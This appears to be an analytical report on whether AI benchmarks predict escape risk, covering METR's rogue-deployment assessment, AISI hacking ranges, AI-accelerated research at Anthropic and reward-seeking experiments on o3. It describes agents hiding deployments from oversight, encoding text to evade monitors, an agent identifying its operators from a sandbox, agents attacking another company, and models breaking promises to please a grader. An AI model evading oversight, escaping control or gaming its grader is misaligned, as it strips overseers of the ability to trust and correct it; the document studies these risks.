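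AISI judged the models of 2025 unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because the test tasks were simplified and a real attempt would require several actions in sequence without detection. Those models are now more than a year old, and AISI has since tested related skills. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of the closed environments they run in. In April it described what an open-source agent, OpenClaw, had learned from inside such an environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent would need to gather such facts to anticipate opponents, but it would also have to predict what those people would do.

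Newer results on making money are much less impressive than the RepliBench scores. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as it could. It earned nothing in any of four runs. Many people would also fail to make a profit in four days, so this is weak evidence about what an agent could earn in a year. But it shows the difference between passing a bank's identity check, which has a known procedure, and finding something that strangers will pay for. An agent that could break into other people's computers might not need to earn anything.

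### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the fullest attempt to reason from task results to risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR then asked whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment and keep it going.

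METR organised the evidence under means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). A time horizon is evidence only about means, and METR did not rely on it even there. It assessed means with six benchmarks, information about real work at the companies, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

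Agents were strong wherever they could easily check their progress, such as when searching for security flaws, optimising programs or rebuilding existing ones. On such projects they completed work that takes human experts days or weeks. METR found that they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries, which are the abilities that bounded tasks test least.

Some of the agents' mistakes were basic. According to 80,000 Hours, models often tried to hide text from other AI systems by writing it in Base64, a standard encoding that those systems can read as easily as plain English. Agents also gave incoherent justifications and checked on their own sabotage in ways that attracted attention.

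A METR researcher working inside Anthropic also wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the company's oversight. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling the two groups apart. With only 32 items, guessing will usually produce a score between about a third and two-thirds, so the test could have missed a modest ability. Still, the most capable models that METR examined solved almost all of its software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours. If models that are skilled at software reliably had good strategic judgement too, Anthropic's best models should have done much better than guessing.

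According to METR, agents do badly where they can't improve through many small attempts with quick feedback. An intruder who plans to try a hundred ways to hide may set off an investigation on the second attempt, and won't find out which of the others would have worked. The same problem makes it hard to train agents to be stealthy.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. They could obtain about as much computing power as the employee they worked for could, set up machines to run other agents, and hide this from casual oversight. They could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

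Surviving for a month is much harder than hiding for a day. If a deployment has a 10% chance of discovery each day, its chance of lasting 30 days is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the agents became careful enough to cut the daily risk to 1%, that chance would rise to 74%. Agents could therefore become able to survive for long periods quite suddenly, after a period in which their stealth improved without any obvious effect.

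Running many deployments could also help the agents. If each of twenty deployments had a 4% chance of lasting the month, there would be about a 56% chance that at least one survived, provided that finding one didn't lead staff to the others. In a serious investigation it probably would, because staff would search everywhere for the same accounts, commands and network traffic. The agents would therefore have to make their deployments different from one another, which again requires them to anticipate the search.

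METR acknowledges weaknesses in its assessment. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. Companies could also redact what they had shared, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These arrangements are more likely to have made the published assessment understate the risk than overstate it. The conclusion also rests on judgement, since METR has no formula for converting benchmark scores and informal observations into a probability of escape.

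METR's assessment is also dated, since it covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. If time horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since then, they have grown about fivefold. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The finding that agents could not sustain a deployment is therefore weak evidence of what December's models can do. But fivefold growth in the time horizon would not show that they can now sustain one, because nobody has measured a comparable trend for stealth or strategy.

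### From short exercises to a long attack

Of the skills an escape might involve, breaking into a network is the easiest to test at full length. AISI began with short exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

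These exercises test single skills, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out many steps in sequence. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By May a newer version had succeeded in six of ten and had also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version could not finish.

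A small gain in reliability per step could account for that improvement. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% completion rate would imply 96.3% reliability on each step, and a 60% rate would imply 98.4%. With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six completions could easily be luck, though the first success on Cooling Tower suggests it wasn't. The steps were probably not equally hard. At 96.3% per step, the model should have completed about 18 steps on average before its first failure, but it averaged 22, as you would expect if most of the difficulty lay in a few late steps.

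The short exercises gave some warning of these results. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon on its short cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, using an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could no longer measure their horizons well, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Scores on the short tasks had therefore risen steeply before any model completed a long attack, as a leading indicator should, but they didn't show when the first completion would come.

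AISI meant its next test to last longer. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no route that the designers had deliberately left open. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two models had solved it in every completed run.

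| AISI's report (2026) | Range | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
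| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of that level by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

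The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. A setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, but without login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching and responding. The Last Ones did not even have defensive software, and an agent there faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered an alarm.

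For the question of escape, the test's most important limitation is that it had no security team. The median attack took 15 hours, which would give staff at a real company most of two working days to notice it. AISI's result shows that an agent can get through a hardened network on its own, and so might obtain computing power that nobody has given it. It doesn't show that the agent could stay in the network once somebody started looking for it.

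Tests on real products suggest that the ranges are easier than some real-world targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". On a separate set of short exercises, including some in evasion, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. A model can therefore solve nearly all of a set of short exercises and still fail on the hardest real targets.

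### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that even an agent that passed all these tests would not necessarily be able to escape human control. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from power, its ability to change the world around it. An agent's power depends on the accounts, machines and money it can reach, and on the defences that other people maintain. A perfectly written phishing email achieves nothing if a filter blocks it, or if logging in also requires a code from the victim's phone.

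Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that institutions determine how quickly AI gains power. Organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and they normally want to see a system do minor jobs well before they trust it with important ones. A model's capability could therefore grow enormously in a year while its power hardly changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, their November 2026 paper with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they still expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI affects society, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

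Capability can be a means of getting power. A person with no authority in a company can gain a great deal by breaking into its systems, and so could an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for this, but it requires defences and access restrictions to hold well enough that more capability doesn't quickly become more power. Events in 2026 provide evidence on both sides.

In real attacks, much still depends on defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. The AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave a typical attacker no new abilities. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems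 during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Better security practice would have stopped many such intrusions, however capable the model.

Zero Energy is evidence against relying on good practice alone. Its designers followed many standard precautions, and the models still got through every time. A sceptic can fairly reply that a real defence includes people who respond to alarms, though many organisations have no such team at night and some have none at all. The sceptical claim now depends more on active defenders than it did before December, and AISI has not yet published a test on its ranges that includes them.

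The evidence on access is less favourable to the sceptics, at least inside AI companies. Agents there already did significant engineering work in early 2026, and METR found that they could obtain about as much computing power as the employees who used them. The agents didn't have to outwit anyone, because the companies granted the access to get work done. AISI found a similar trend in finance. Among more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services, a growing share of new ones in the first half of 2025 let agents act, for example by transferring assets, as well as read data.

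Access restrictions can still work where companies impose them. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, according to 80,000 Hours. An agent could not get around that rule by programming faster. It would have to deceive someone, find a flaw in the system that enforces the rule, or do without access to the weights by running on the company's own machines.

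Limits on who may use a model are less durable. In mid-2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Restricting the best closed models might therefore give defenders about half a year, though AISI warned that open models might not match the latest jumps in performance as quickly. An agent built on an open-weight model would also not need to steal its weights, which would remove one obstacle to replication.

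Institutions seem to have delayed the effects of these capabilities. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. Software makers then released security fixes at record rates. As late as 3 November, experts had seen no rise in the exploitation of flaws to match the number that AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the increase in AI-assisted attacks. That increase began roughly five months after the first completion of The Last Ones, which is a real delay but a short one by the standards of institutional change.

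Institutions' slowness to adopt AI can also increase the danger. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so automated defences will struggle to keep up. A bank has to test a security agent before letting it change live systems, while a criminal can try an agent without such tests. Slow adoption protects people when an AI system needs an institution's cooperation to gain power, as it would to run a hospital or approve loans. It protects them much less against a system that breaks in, and least of all at AI companies, which adopt agents faster than almost anyone and own the computing power that an escaped system would need.

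## Do the scores foretell AI that speeds up AI research?

AI companies use their agents to help develop the next generation of models. The fourth step of the early-warning argument is that agents' growing ability speeds up this research, so stronger systems arrive sooner. That matters because tests and safeguards take time to build. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which two models have already solved. If AI progress doubles in speed, a safeguard that takes a year to develop will have to handle models that would previously have taken two years to arrive. Companies could then be running systems much stronger than any that outsiders have tested.

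Public evidence on this step used to be thin. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also said the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research alone. Later in the year, Anthropic gave METR access to data on the research itself.

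### METR's assessment at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, staff numbers, the use of AI and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the team also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

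METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before then:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
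| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmark data alone are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

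A lasting change in the rate of progress looks more likely when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then grew at the old rate. The scores of later internal models don't fit that explanation well.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The 80% figure is a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet, on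 its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs that it soon might.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR's figure of two is therefore partly expert opinion, and Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous. Bot Mutiny adds that METR could lose access in future for its criticism of redactions, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict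 reviewed this person's work.

The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so a doubling on AECI does not necessarily mean every kind of ability is growing twice as fast.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, progress must reach, or be expected to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

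In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration of AI research below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its "early warning threshold".

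On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its general pace of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than by what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, considers the statements compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole.

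A threshold that counts expected progress can give people more time than one that requires proof. But outsiders can't verify a company's expectations, and Anthropic had reasons to prefer a later date as well as reasons to be cautious. A company could describe the 1.97 in the private report as "about two" or "less than two", and much can depend on which it chooses.

### From doubled progress to research labour

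If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

She treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements that get the same result from less computing power. Growth rates of a product add together. Suppose that compute multipliers used to supply a share s of total growth, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For total growth to double, growth in compute multipliers must rise by a factor of

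(2 − (1 − s)) ÷ s = (1 + s) ÷ s

The factor is 2.5 if s is two-thirds and 3 if s is one-half. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

rate of software progress = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

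If experiment compute has not grown faster than before, the whole increase has to come from labour. Doubling the rate of software progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her range of 4 to 9.

That range applies to the start of the acceleration. Cotra also assumes that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Companies used to offset this by hiring, but faster progress exhausts ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about the same rate as before. After several months, she thinks, the necessary gain might be about tenfold. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, rather than to a larger team, because ten people would get much less than ten times as much done as one.

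The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If progress has sped up by only 1.3 times, the low figure that would not surprise METR, the same method gives a labour gain of 2.1 to 2.6. The result also depends on weighting labour and experiments equally. A two- to threefold rise in software progress would need 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour if labour counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, and 10 to 39 times if those weights were reversed.

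In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's tenfold figure. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence, and developers in its own 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A tenfold gain over a whole working day is also hard to achieve, because even if AI did everything else instantly, the work it didn't speed up could take no more than a tenth of the original day. An hour of meetings a day would use up most of that. Anthropic's staff may have felt 12 times faster only at the tasks they gave to AI, which would be a much smaller gain overall.

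### Three links in a feedback loop

A tenfold gain in labour would be especially important if it led to better AI, and so to a larger gain. Tom Davidson, who writes about feedback loops in AI progress, regards METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He thinks it is only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

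The second claim depends on whether the loop can sustain itself without faster growth in computing power. As a simplified example, suppose one point of added capability speeds up research enough to produce another 0.8 points. Those produce another 0.64, and so on, until the total levels off at five. If each point instead produced 1.1 more, the gains would keep growing. Davidson divides the loop into three links, and a weak link could keep the gain from each point below one.

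For AI to speed up AI research, gains in capability must first lead to more useful research work. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a large rise in effective labour. The link could still fail if the next gains come on tasks whose results can be checked, while research is held up by decisions that agents make badly, such as which direction to pursue.

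The extra labour then has to increase total research effort, even though experiments also need computing power. Some economists expected a shortage of computing power to cancel most of the benefit. Davidson thinks a doubling of progress rules out the strongest form of that view, but he always found it more plausible that the shortage would appear later. Some algorithms may work only at very large scale, in which case researchers couldn't find them without bigger training runs. METR saw no foreseeable bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

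Finally, the greater effort has to produce more capable AI. Ideas may become so hard to find that even a much larger effort yields little. Davidson has become slightly more optimistic about this link because some recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which was unexpectedly productive. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration have to rely more on this link to explain why progress became faster.

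Davidson thinks that whether a self-sustaining loop will occur "could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he doesn't think society could handle that.

### Choosing experiments

A laboratory with limited computing power can still go faster if it chooses its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research problems. The model being tested, called the Researcher, decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. A separate agent, the Coder, did all the programming. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher could not score higher by being better at programming. The research problem was fixed too.

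Each run had 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. At least two of 24 human experts also attempted each problem, with the same Coder and budget. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt for comparison. If a model needs 20 hours to match a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is two.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. But their final scores, measured against the expert's result and ignoring the computing power used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration.

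Both results can be right because scores usually improve slowly late in a run. Suppose the expert's score rises from 95 after 20 hours to 100 after 40. A model that is always about 5% ahead would reach 100 in about 20 hours, so its multiplier would be two even though its final result is only slightly better. The multiplier is the better measure for a company that wants to run more experiments on the same chips. The final scores are stronger evidence of whether AI is getting better at finding solutions that experts would miss.

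Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 submissions from AI models, and it found no component that was new to the literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either, so the lack of new components may be due to the problems as much as to the models. The experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was real. The best experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

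Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the problems, which made them more like ordinary research. The multipliers of two models fell to 49% and 40% of their normal values. Neither drop was statistically significant, and because the drops were proportionally similar, there was no sign that messier conditions slow the growth in multipliers.

The test did not measure whether agents can pick a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined a related skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing. Agents may therefore be better than experts at running a research project efficiently but worse at deciding which project to run. So the first link in Davidson's loop looks strong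 for work within a project but uncertain for the choice between projects.

### Had time horizons predicted the acceleration?

Time horizons rose for years before METR found that AI was speeding up research. People who took the rise seriously expected this to happen at some point, so the trend was an accurate guide to the direction of change but a much worse guide to its timing.

*METR Time Horizons*, an earlier forum post on the trend, projected horizons of about six months in early 2028 and included a guess that this would be enough to speed up companies' research about twofold. METR estimates a twofold speed-up for October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about 27 hours. Six working months is about 1,000 hours, so the speed-up seems to have come more than a year early, at a horizon 37 times shorter than expected. Anthropic's internal models probably had longer horizons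 than the public ones, but the gap between 27 and 1,000 hours is 5.2 doublings, or about a year and a half of growth at the recent pace.

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project called the time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had to estimate what horizon such an AI would need, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the three thought the method had "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon would correspond to full automation. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

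Even so, they did not expect METR's findings, which they interpret as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that much by November. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These forecasters may have underestimated AI, or METR's estimate may be too high. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

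The time horizon did not clearly show the acceleration while it was happening, either. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 110 days for public models from several developers. METR's estimate of the speed-up for such models was 1.4-fold, which would have cut the earlier doubling time of 131 days to about 94 if horizons followed AECI. The difference between 94 and 110 is too small to mean anything, especially as another estimate of the earlier doubling time was 89 days. The 1.9-fold speed-up would imply about 69 days, but that estimate does not cover the same set of models.

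Using benchmarks to predict the acceleration of AI research is also somewhat circular. AECI is itself built from benchmark scores, so METR's headline finding is that scores on well-specified tasks have started to rise faster. If time horizons and AECI agreed, that would partly be because they test the same abilities. The internal evidence METR saw might be a more independent check, but most of it is secret. For now, a rising time horizon is a reason to expect faster AI research but a poor guide to when it will happen. On the evidence so far, people who use it to set a date risk preparing too late.

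### Forecasts for 2027 and for mid-century

After METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the forecasters expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. The term means AI that a company would choose to use alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo previously had the earliest forecast, a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029.

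The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). Their dates assume the milestone is reached this century.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human ones | Probably in 2027 |
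| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April and May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, April and May 2026 | Same as the experts' | Median 2047 |

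The first and third rows could both be right. AI could take over AI research, where results are fairly easy to check, long before it outperformed lawyers and teachers. The second row is harder to reconcile with the panel's dates, because an AI better than top experts at virtually everything would outperform good professionals in nearly every office job. The panel's question requires success in every such occupation, so one difficult profession could delay the date by years, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of two decades. Most of the gap is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

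The panel answered about six months before METR published its assessment, so it couldn't consider that evidence. Lifland and colleagues call the assessment the largest single influence on their new forecasts. They used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. Extending recent progress in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending staff members' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of their model in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026.

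These methods draw on overlapping data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February date also relies on the model's most extreme runs, because a 1.7-fold acceleration was very unlikely under the model, and nobody has been able to test the model in that range. If METR's figure is too high, the date will move later, but the trend in research taste would still be a reason to expect rapid progress.

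The condition that nobody slows development may not hold. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports from late November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI also backed a slower pace but did not commit to specific measures. If companies slow down, the predicted systems might not appear in 2027 even if the forecasters were right about what AI research could have achieved.

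## Can a capability score foretell how a system will behave?

The fifth step of the early-warning argument is that some systems would use their ability against their operators' wishes. The argument needs this step because faster AI research would bring stronger systems sooner, but a strong system that does only what its operators want will not try to escape from them. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test of the agents' hacking skills, so researchers can now check which earlier measurements, if any, pointed to such behaviour.

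### Ability and propensity

A capability score estimates how often an agent succeeds when it tries to do something. The risk also depends on how often it tries:

probability of harm = probability of an attempt × probability that the attempt succeeds

Suppose one agent attempts a break-in at one opportunity in a million and succeeds in 90% of its attempts. Another attempts one at one opportunity in a thousand and succeeds in 10%. The second agent has a far lower capability score, but is about 110 times as likely to do harm at any given opportunity.

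Ability limits which behaviour people see. An agent that can't break into a company's servers will never do it, even if it would with more skill. As scores rise, an existing inclination can start to cause incidents, and observers may mistake the model's greater skill for a change in its motives.

Tests of the usual size also tend to miss rare behaviour. METR runs an agent six times on each of 228 tasks, for a total of 1,368 runs. If the agent did something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, METR would have about a 13% chance of seeing it at least once. A company that launched 30,000 copies of the same agent would have a 95% chance of at least one dangerous run. Both figures assume that the runs don't influence one another, an assumption that failed in July.

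### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Ability and propensity are logically separate, but the same training could affect both. In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually a program or another AI model) scores a model's attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more common. A model can earn a high score by doing the task as intended, or by working out what the grader checks and aiming at that. Researchers call the second approach reward-seeking.

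Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, though people often confuse them. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of every combination:

| | Reasons about what earns reward | Doesn't reason about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats | Rigs a program to pass its tests after concluding that this will score higher | A simple boat-racing agent learns to spin in circles because that happens to earn reward |
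| Doesn't cheat | Could rig the program, but expects a grader to notice | Solves the task as its designers intended |

Counting how often a model cheats can't distinguish one that avoids cheating only because it might get caught from one that simply does the work. They would behave differently only if the first predicted that nobody would check, or that the grader would reward something the model's developers didn't want.

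### What o3 did when its beliefs about the grader changed

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research used this difference to measure reward-seeking (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly. They tested checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

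The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint. They trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that required choosing between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

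The opposite preferences were essential because, in preliminary trials with only one authority, models often assumed that other authorities would agree with it. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to please its developers.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
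|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to be rewarded, and much less honest when it expected the opposite. Further training had made its honesty depend on what it expected the grader to reward. An evaluator who tested the late checkpoint with a grader that clearly rewarded honesty would have formed a good impression of it.

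The team found a similar trend in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little. That makes it unlikely that training had simply made the model more responsive to anything it read.

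Deliberately training a model to cheat also had a large effect. The behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. In versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift was 86 points.

These results come from one company's models, and the o3 checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model receives. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on one model, so it can't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason to doubt that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

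### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

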